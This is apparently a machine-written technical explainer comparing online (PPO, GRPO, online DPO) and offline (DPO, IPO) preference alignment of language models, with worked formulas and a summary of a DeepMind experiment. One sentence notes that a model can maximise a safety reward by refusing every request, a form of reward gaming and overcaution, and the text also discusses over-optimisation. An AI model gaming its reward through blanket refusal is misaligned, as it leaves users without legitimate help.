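# Online versus offline preference alignment of language models: when PPO-style RLHF is worth its cost over a fixed preference dataset

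## What is the difference between online and offline preference alignment?

Preference alignment is a stage of training in which a language model learns to give the answers that people prefer. Offline alignment uses a fixed set of ranked answers collected before training. In online alignment, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one is scored as it is produced. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the best-known online method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is the main algorithm in classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT. Online training takes more computing power and engineering, so developers need to know what benefits it brings.

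### What both methods start from

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, where it learns to continue whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, still by next-word prediction, until it answers questions instead of extending them.

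Fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate, but doesn't show it what to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference pairs provide this information. Each consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label marking the better one. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI judges, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons such data work well. Because the label is only relative, the model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong. Besides paid workers, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, list other language models and votes on public forums such as Reddit as sources of labels.

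To turn labels into something a training run can optimise, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores higher by 1, its chance is 73%; by 2, 88%; and by 3, 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another. The formula is an approximation because it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it treats disagreement between judges as noise around one shared ranking.

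A reward model is a network fitted to this formula. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a small output layer that produces one number, and train the whole network on the preference pairs. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). A pair ranked correctly by a score gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, while a pair ranked wrongly by the same gap adds 1.31, so most of the correction comes from the wrongly ranked pairs. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no human has read.

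### The goal that PPO and DPO share

High scores alone make a poor target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the case of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. Reward models also contain errors, and hard optimisation amplifies them. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. The shared goal therefore has two terms:

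maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The policy π is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

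A toy example shows how β, the weight on the KL penalty, affects the best policy. Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers to a prompt with equal probability, and the better one scores 1 point higher. Shifting the probabilities to 90% and 10% raises the average score by 0.4 and produces a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference model. The penalty is β times that divergence, so it is under 0.04 at β = 0.1 but cancels almost the whole gain at β = 1. In general, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In this example, that gives the better answer a probability of 73% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

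PPO and DPO seek this optimum in different ways. PPO first trains a reward model, then samples answers from the policy and uses the reward model's scores to update the policy. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the mathematical link between scores and the optimal policy, so it needs no separate reward model or new answers.

### Two questions behind one word

In a training run of this kind, "online" can describe the origin of the answers or the timing of the judgements.

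An answer is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if an older version or a different model did. People may compare answers only before training starts, or they may keep comparing them as the model changes. A reward model allows training on on-policy answers without new human comparisons, because it can score thousands of new answers an hour after being trained on comparisons people made months earlier. Generating new answers takes GPU time, while collecting new judgements takes people's time.

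Five common set-ups fall in different places on these two axes.

| Set-up | Who wrote the answers | When people judged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Mostly other models | Before training, if at all |
| Classic PPO with a frozen reward model | The current policy | Before training |
| Semi-online or iterative DPO | A recent copy of the policy | Usually before training; an automatic judge labels the new pairs |
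| RLHF with labels gathered during training | The current policy, or a copy up to some weeks old | During training |
| Live updating | The deployed policy | During training, as users react to it |

**DPO on a public dataset** is offline on both counts. A popular choice is UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs and was built by having a strong language model rate answers from a range of other models. Preference datasets for DPO vary in how many answers come from the model being trained. The Allen Institute for AI included some of its own model's answers in the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024. For its later Olmo 3, it took the preferred answers from one Qwen model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one, so none came from Olmo. If a team samples every pair from its own starting model, the data are on-policy for the first update, and each update then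 moves the model a little further from the one that produced them.

Classic PPO generates answers online, during training, but usually relies on human labels collected offline, beforehand. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The policy then trained on a further 31,000 prompts, writing answers that the reward model scored. Ivison and colleagues note that PPO uses extra answers from the model but the same amount of labelled data as DPO. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) explains that developers collect a dataset once and use it in place of live human feedback because having a person react to every answer, though ideal, would be too expensive.

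The DPO loss works on pairs from any source, including the policy itself, so DPO can also be run **semi-online**, between the offline and online extremes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with a single parameter, s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. An infinite s gives ordinary offline DPO, because that model never changes, while s = 1 gives fully online DPO, because the newest policy generates every batch. The experiments also included s values of 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO, an older practice, is closer to the offline end because it makes a full pass over the data before each refresh.

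No person labelled the new pairs in these experiments. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues scored each batch of answers with an existing reward model and paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, they used a verifiable reward, a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes another variant, which samples two answers from the current policy at every step and uses another language model to pick the better one. These judgements are made during training, but they add no new human opinion because the judge stays the same, so the table counts only human judgements.

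**RLHF with labels gathered during training** is online on both axes. In an early example from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to each new version of the assistant and chose between two replies at every turn. Roughly once a week, the team retrained the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset and gave the new version to the crowdworkers. New labels are needed because, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, a reward model trained only on the starting model's answers has seen few very good ones, so its scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Labeling the new answers corrects this, but it takes money and time.

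The loop of collecting labels and updating the model can be looser or tighter than a weekly cycle. Meta began Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and, according to Xiong and colleagues, kept them in the training data as new human labels came in. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. They could do so because they simulated the human labellers with a large reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback, whereas real labellers would have to work fast enough to keep up with the updates.

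In **live updating**, a company retrains a deployed model at short intervals on its users' reactions instead of labellers' judgements. At the code editor Cursor, the interval has been as short as five hours. Live updating matches Anthropic's weekly loop on both axes but differs in who judges the answers. A crowdworker has instructions and compares two answers side by side. A user mostly sees one answer and leaves a thumbs-up or, more often, an indirect trace. Lambert mentions time on a page, closed tabs and repeated questions. Such traces are plentiful and cheap, but they are not preference pairs, and scoring a closed tab involves guessing why the user left. Many products also show users two answers and ask which is better, but this is live updating only if the replies are used to retrain the model, and some companies use them only for evaluation.

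### One training run, two names

Classic PPO causes most of the confusion in the literature because it is online by one test and offline by the other. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the test of origin. They call an algorithm online if it samples answers from the current policy, even though its reward model is trained on the same fixed pairs as the offline algorithm. Ivison and colleagues use the word in the same way. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise uses "offline" only for DPO and related methods trained on static data, and classifies PPO as an iterative method.

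Xiong and colleagues classify methods by when preferences are collected, so they use the term "offline PPO" for PPO runs in which no human is consulted after training begins. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes the same distinction and calls an algorithm online if it can query the source of preferences during training. Asghari and colleagues do too, and use "offline RLHF" for a run in which the policy samples its own answers at every step. Lambert notes that "on-policy" is also used loosely in discussions of datasets, where it often means only that the answers come from the same family of models.

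Either convention is acceptable, but mixing them leads to misread results. Asghari and colleagues report that their best online method needs less than a tenth of the labels of offline RLHF, but their baseline is a method that Tang and colleagues would call online, not DPO. The saving comes from gathering labels during training and choosing carefully which answers to compare. The gap that Tang and colleagues measured comes from fresh answers alone, with no new labels on either side. That kind of evidence is more relevant to a team that has a fixed preference dataset and is considering adding PPO, while evidence like Asghari and colleagues' is for a team that can still hire labellers.

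Used alone, "online alignment" is best kept for the first sense, which is training on answers that the current policy generates during training and that are scored as they are generated. Fresh human labels then need to be mentioned separately.

### From 2017 to the reasoning models

RLHF began online on both axes. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short clips of play, and the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agents trained. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT made it a standard recipe in 2022: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then PPO. DPO appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert, it had little impact until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and through 2024 it was the default for open models. Online training then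 returned with reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, which learned largely from problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and so needs no second network to estimate how well an answer is going. In this kind of training, the answers are on-policy and no human judges them. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of those used to pretrain the underlying model. By 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling such training could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

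## How do PPO and DPO learn from the same preferences?

PPO and DPO have the same goal and can learn from the same dataset. PPO's updates raise the probability of tokens that led to good scores, while DPO's raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy observes a state, picks an action and collects rewards. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A 200-token answer is therefore a sequence of 200 actions.

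In each PPO step, the policy generates an answer to every prompt in a batch, and the training program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token it generated. The reward model then scores each complete answer with a single number. Some implementations, including the one in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), subtract a fixed amount from the score if the answer reached the length limit.

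The KL penalty applies token by token. For token t, given everything before it, the reward is:

reward(t) = −β · [log π(t) − log π_ref(t)], plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

The bracket is the token's log-ratio, which is positive if the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. Suppose a four-token answer scores 1.5, β is 0.05, and the log-ratios are 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.6. The token rewards are −0.015, 0.005, −0.02 and 1.5. Their sum, called the return, is 1.5 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.47. The second token's reward is slightly positive because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does. Over many sampled answers, the summed log-ratios average to the KL divergence, so a policy that maximises the average return also maximises the shared goal.

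Even a deduction of 0.03 can matter, because log-ratios grow during training and long answers contain many tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of OpenAI's InstructGPT were best with a penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 for most runs but 0.0325 with their 70-billion-parameter reward models, because a weaker penalty improved those runs but not runs with smaller reward models. One plausible reason is that a more accurate reward model can withstand harder optimisation.

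A return of 1.47 means little by itself, since almost any answer to an easy prompt might get 1.6. PPO therefore compares it with the output of a value model, which predicts the final return from the prompt and the tokens so far. Ivison and colleagues start this model as a copy of the reward model. A token's advantage is the actual return minus the value model's prediction just before that token. If the value model predicted 1.0 from the prompt alone, the first token has an advantage of 1.47 − 1.0 = 0.47. If it predicted 1.6 after two tokens and the remaining return was 1.48, the third token has an advantage of 1.48 − 1.6 = −0.12. Training then makes the first token more likely and the third less likely, even though they belong to the same answer.

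These figures use the actual return, which is noisy because one lucky ending gives credit to every token before it. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which blends in the value model's later predictions:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …

δ(t) = reward(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

Here V(t) is the predicted return just before token t, and V is zero once the answer has ended. Setting λ = 1 reproduces the calculation above. Smaller values reduce the noise but let the value model's errors into the update. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward rose with λ, so in that setting the noise did less harm than the value model's errors.

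The last part of the step changes the policy. For each token, PPO computes a ratio:

ρ(t) = π(t) / π_old(t)

π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, exactly as it was at that moment. The loss is:

L_PPO = −average of min( ρ(t)·A(t), clip(ρ(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A(t) )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

π_old and the reference model are both earlier versions of the policy, but in classic PPO the reference model stays fixed for the whole run and limits total drift, while π_old is reset to the current policy for each batch and limits how far the policy moves on that batch of answers. Because of this reset, ρ starts at 1 for every new batch, even after a thousand batches, when the policy may be a long way from the reference model.

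PPO uses the ratio ρ because it makes several updates on the same answers. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them, and multiplying by ρ corrects for the difference. The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies are far apart, so clipping removes the incentive to move further from the old policy. For the token with an advantage of 0.47, a 10% rise in probability increases its term in the average to 0.52, and a 20% rise increases it to 0.56. A 50% rise also gives 0.56, because clipping stops the term from growing beyond that point. For the token with an advantage of −0.12, the gain ends once its probability has fallen by 20%.

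Clipping has no effect on changes in the wrong direction. If an update makes the bad token 50% more likely, PPO uses the unclipped value of −0.18 because it is lower than the clipped −0.144, and the next update still pushes the token's probability back down. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but doesn't limit the ratio or the KL divergence directly. A token's ratio can still pass 1.2 because updates made for other tokens change the same network weights.

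The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks, which Schulman and colleagues scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty in place of clipping, and −0.39 with neither. Language models seem to need clipping much less. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected under 5% of the loss in an average batch, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. They argue that large, destructive updates are rare because a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, whereas a robot policy starts from random weights.

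The value model learns in the same step, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns:

L_value = average of (V(t) − return from token t onwards)²

The program then discards the answers, and the updated policy writes the next batch. Classic PPO therefore holds four networks in memory:

- the policy, which writes the answers and learns from them
- the value model, which predicts returns and also learns
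- the reward model, which is frozen and scores complete answers
- the reference model, which is frozen and supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

π_old doesn't need a fifth network, because the program stored its token probabilities when it sampled the answers.

### GRPO and the missing value model

The value model is usually as large as the reward model and has to keep up with a changing policy. GRPO replaces it with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. In the form that Lanchantin and colleagues give, the advantage and the loss for answer i are:

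A(i) = r(i) − mean of r over the group

L_GRPO = −sum over all answers and tokens of min( ρ(i,t)·A(i), clip(ρ(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A(i) )

GRPO adds the KL penalty to this loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. The original GRPO also adjusts for the length of each answer. Lanchantin and colleagues omit this adjustment because later work found that it can bias training.

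Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and two are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.5, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so unlike PPO, it cannot reward a good opening and penalise a bad ending in the same answer. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that little is lost, because the reward model scores only complete answers and the value model has to estimate how much each token contributed. They treat the whole answer as one action. Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group. In the maths example, this gives advantages of 0.67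 and −0.67, which are 4/3 times GRPO's. They also tested a simpler policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. Its win rates were 3.2% to 20.3% better than PPO's across their models and datasets, though part of that gap may come from tuning, because PPO is sensitive to its settings.

GRPO has a theoretical weakness when it reuses answers from an earlier policy. The proof that PPO's per-token ratio properly corrects for old samples assumes that each token has its own advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues note that this proof doesn't apply to GRPO, which assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer. They therefore ran GRPO only on answers from the current policy, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

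### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy for the shared goal. The rule given earlier for that policy is, as a formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer y. To see why this policy is the best, use the formula to replace r in the goal. For each prompt, the goal becomes:

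β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

The formula is no use for computing the best policy directly, because Z(x) has far too many terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearrange it to express the score in terms of the policy:

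r(x,y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

An answer's score is therefore β times its log-ratio, plus β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) cancels, and there is no need to compute Z(x), the sum over all possible answers.

The earlier example of two equally likely answers, scored 1 point apart, confirms this. At β = 1, the best policy gave them probabilities of 73% and 27%, so their log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. These differ by 1, the original gap in scores.

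DPO puts the policy in training in place of π_opt and fits it to the labels with the loss normally used for a reward model. Writing ℓ(y) for log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the loss for one pair is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)] )

The quantity inside σ is the margin. The policy now serves as its own reward model, and β·ℓ(y) is its implicit score for answer y.

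Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The chosen answer therefore has a 62% chance of winning the comparison under the policy's implicit scores, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, the policy is the same as the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

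Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's strength is β times the probability, according to the implicit scores, that the rejected answer is better. That probability is 38% for this pair, 50% at the start of training, and 62% for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises and lowers the same two probabilities without this weighting, and the model degenerated. One of its summaries of a Reddit post was little more than the word "when" repeated.

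Only the difference between the log-ratios affects the loss. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the policy would then be less likely than the reference model to write the preferred answer.

The DPO loss has no separate KL term because β determines how far the policy must move to match the labels. If 73% of labellers prefer one answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 1. This requires a log-ratio difference of 1 at β = 1, but 10 at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in PPO.

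Rafailov and colleagues print the loss as a short Python function and use β = 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs by default. If the pairs came from another model, they first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference. Otherwise the reference model might assign both answers very low probabilities, which would be a poor baseline.

### When the two methods have the same optimum

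The derivation shows that PPO-style RLHF and DPO have the same best policy under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the main ones, and others are implicit in the proofs:

- **Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.** There must be one score per answer that accounts for every comparison.
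- **The reference model gives every answer some probability, and β is above zero.** Language models usually meet this condition, though the probabilities may be minute.
- **The comparisons cover the possible answers, with enough labels to show the true preference rates.** The proof concerns averages over all comparisons, whereas a real dataset has a few pairs per prompt.
- **Both methods reach their best solution.** In RLHF, the reward model must fit the preferences perfectly and PPO must then find the best policy for it. In DPO, the policy network must be flexible enough to represent that policy, and training must find it.

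Real datasets fall well short on coverage. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ultra-DPO* that DPO learns scores only for the answers in its labelled pairs, so the data don't determine the implicit score of any other answer. RLHF also trains on other answers, but it relies on the reward model's estimates to score them. The two methods can therefore produce different policies from the same labels.

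PPO's updates follow a noisy estimate of how to raise the average reward, based on the answers it sampled. DPO's loss can be computed exactly for each preference pair, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theorem establishes how much the expected reward improves when that loss falls.

### IPO and labels that are too certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified a weakness in the DPO loss when every label for a pair agrees. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

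Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer and three randomly chosen people label the pair, all three will choose that answer about half the time. With one label per pair, which is typical, every pair looks unanimous. Classic RLHF has some protection because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the labels closely enough to produce infinite scores.

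Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. In place of a Bradley–Terry score, it uses the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the policy that produced the dataset. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some weight. IPO also doesn't assume a single ranking of answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that it can therefore handle preferences that run in a circle. The loss for one pair is:

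L_IPO = ( ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target difference is 5. The pair above has log-ratios of +2 and −3, which differ by exactly 5, so its IPO loss is zero and training on it has no effect. DPO would continue to increase the difference. If the difference grew to 8, the DPO loss would fall further, to 0.37, while the IPO loss would rise to 9 and IPO training would reduce the difference.

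Disagreement among labellers also affects the DPO and IPO losses differently. For a single pair at β = 0.1 with labellers split 80–20, the difference that minimizes the loss is about 14 under DPO and 3 under IPO. If the labellers are unanimous, it is infinite under DPO and 5 under IPO.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows a drawback of IPO's fixed target, which is that IPO aims for the same improvement over the reference model however wrong that model was. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by e^5, or about 148. If the reference model considered the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the rejected answer is still almost 7 times as likely when IPO's loss reaches zero. Ratios this large are not unusual for whole answers, because the probabilities of hundreds of tokens multiply together. Gheshlaghi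 Azar and colleagues tested IPO against DPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible actions, which confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models.

Other losses of this type use the same log-ratio difference. Lambert credits the first version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as the earliest modern method of this kind. Its later form uses the loss max(0, 1 − margin), which is 0.5 for the pair in the worked example. Once a pair's margin reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the model.

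### Choosing the loss and the data separately

IPO's loss takes the same inputs as DPO's, a prompt with two answers and a label, so IPO can also run on fixed or fresh pairs. PPO and GRPO instead need scores, and their ratio needs the token probabilities of the policy that wrote each answer. A public dataset of ranked answers usually has neither. Even when a dataset has both, the ratio corrects only for small differences between policies. Lanchantin and colleagues note that PPO is often limited to several updates before the policy writes new answers.

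| Loss | What it learns from | Use of fixed pairs | Use of fresh answers | Networks in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scored answers | Only to train the reward model | Yes | Policy, reference, reward and value models |
| GRPO | Groups of scored answers | Only to train the reward model | Yes | Policy and reference models, plus a reward model if no automatic check is available |
| DPO | Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Policy and reference models, plus any judge model if online |
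| IPO | Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Same as DPO |

Changing the data can change which policy minimises a loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the IPO loss but replaces the fixed pairs with pairs sampled from the current policy. Offline IPO trains a policy to beat the one that generated the dataset, whereas online IPO trains it against itself, so the opponent improves during training. The solution to the online version is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat once each side's KL penalty is counted.

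The same change matters less for DPO, at least in theory. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO, so a policy that has reached it gets an average update of zero. The result doesn't exclude other stationary points. But since both versions share this optimum, the result suggests that any benefit DPO gets from fresh answers comes from how training approaches the optimum or from real data not meeting the theorem's conditions.

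Online DPO runs as a loop:

1. Take a batch of prompts and have the current policy write two or more answers to each.
2. Judge the answers with a reward model, a language model or an automatic check.
3. Form a pair from each prompt, with a better answer as chosen and a worse one as rejected. Skip the prompt if the judge cannot separate any of its answers.
4. Compute the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and the reference model, and update the policy with the DPO loss.
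5. Copy the new weights to the model that writes the answers (only every few updates in a semi-online run), then return to step 1 with new prompts.

The reference model can stay fixed or be refreshed along with the model that writes the answers. The update treats the sampled answers as given data, so it doesn't account for how a change in the policy would have changed which answers appeared, an effect that PPO's updates are designed to estimate.

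Using a language model as the judge, as in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), avoids training a reward model. An automatic check for mathematics takes even less compute, but it only marks answers right or wrong, so many prompts produce no usable pair because the policy's answers are all right or all wrong. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs that mixed maths with general requests, the program skipped roughly half of the maths problems in each batch for this reason.

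Online DPO samples and scores answers as PPO does, but it doesn't use a value model or clipping. It also discards some of the reward model's information. Suppose four answers score 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 and 0.2. Pairing the best with the worst leaves out the middle two. The loss also ignores the size of the gap between the paired scores, so it would be the same if they were 1.1 and 1.0. GRPO would use all four answers, with advantages of 1.25, 1.05, −0.75 and −1.55.

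## Does online training give better answers when both methods start from the same preferences?

Online training gives better answers in most controlled comparisons. This is surprising because PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy in theory, and a reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs adds no human judgments beyond those pairs. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure the gap between online and offline training and find its cause.

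### The Google DeepMind experiment

Both arms of the experiment used the IPO loss, because PPO has no obvious offline version, but their training answers came from different sources. Both started from the same 770-million-parameter Google T5 model. The team had already fine-tuned it on every winning and losing answer in the preference datasets, so its own answers resembled those in the data.

Tang and colleagues replaced human judges with a large preference model. They trained this "golden" model, which has 11 billion parameters, on the human labels and then used it to relabel every pair. They treated its labels as the truth, so they could measure the quality of any policy at any time without hiring labellers.

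The offline arm trained on the relabelled pairs directly. The online arm first used them to train a smaller judge, the proxy, which had 770 million parameters, the same as the policy. At each step the policy generated two answers to each of 32 prompts, the proxy picked the better one, and the IPO loss updated the policy. A run of 4,000 steps therefore produced 128,000 new pairs, all labelled by the proxy rather than the golden model.

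The team repeated this on four datasets: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. To score a policy, the golden model compared the policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was an online policy trained with the golden model as judge, so even a 50% win rate would be a strong result. The prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how either method handles unfamiliar requests.

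Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model for many checkpoints, and compared the online and offline arms at equal KL. A comparison of one finished model from each arm could have reflected how far each had moved from its starting point instead of how well it had learned, because a policy that trains for longer or at a higher learning rate usually moves further, and so closer to over-optimisation.

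They also tuned the offline arm more. The online arm used one group of settings, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. For the offline arm they tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, and pooled the results. Without this tuning, the gap would have looked larger than it is, because offline methods are sensitive to their settings. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, ran a wide search over settings on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium and found that DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best setting and its 75th-percentile one.

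Both online and offline training showed over-optimisation, with win rates that rose and then fell as KL grew. Online training had the higher win rate at most KL levels and the higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was clear for summarisation and helpfulness but small for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Online training may not be ahead very close to the starting model, where He and colleagues later found that DPO did better than GRPO.

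### Five possible explanations

An online run produces many more answers than a fixed dataset contains, so Tang and colleagues first tested whether wider coverage explained the gap. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because the new policy starts from the same weights and trains on the same batches. When they shuffled the pairs, training with the IPO loss gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, even though the prompts, answers and labels were unchanged. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result.

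Under this loss, the timing of the answers matters as well as their content. In the original order, the policy trains on each pair just after writing it. After shuffling, a policy near the start of training may train on two polished answers that it would almost never write, while a nearly finished policy may train on mistakes it stopped making thousands of steps earlier. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell markedly with more thorough shuffling.

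To test whether poor answers in the fixed dataset limited offline training, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a high win rate, write both answers in every pair, and had the golden model label them. Even after 20,000 steps, offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and produced a policy far worse than the one that wrote the data. This conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the data cover every possible answer, while a real policy writes only a narrow range.

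A third possibility was that online training benefits from a more accurate judge. A policy can also act as a classifier, through its implicit scores. The proxy was more accurate than policies of the same size, classifying 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. However, a policy's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to the quality of its answers. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly and online policies less than 50%, no better than guessing, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Even among offline checkpoints, higher accuracy was not associated with a higher win rate.

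The difference in training data helps explain this. Offline training reuses the same pairs, and the policy gets better at ranking them. Online training replaces the pairs as the policy changes, so the policy never has a fixed set to learn, but each update acts on answers it is currently likely to write.

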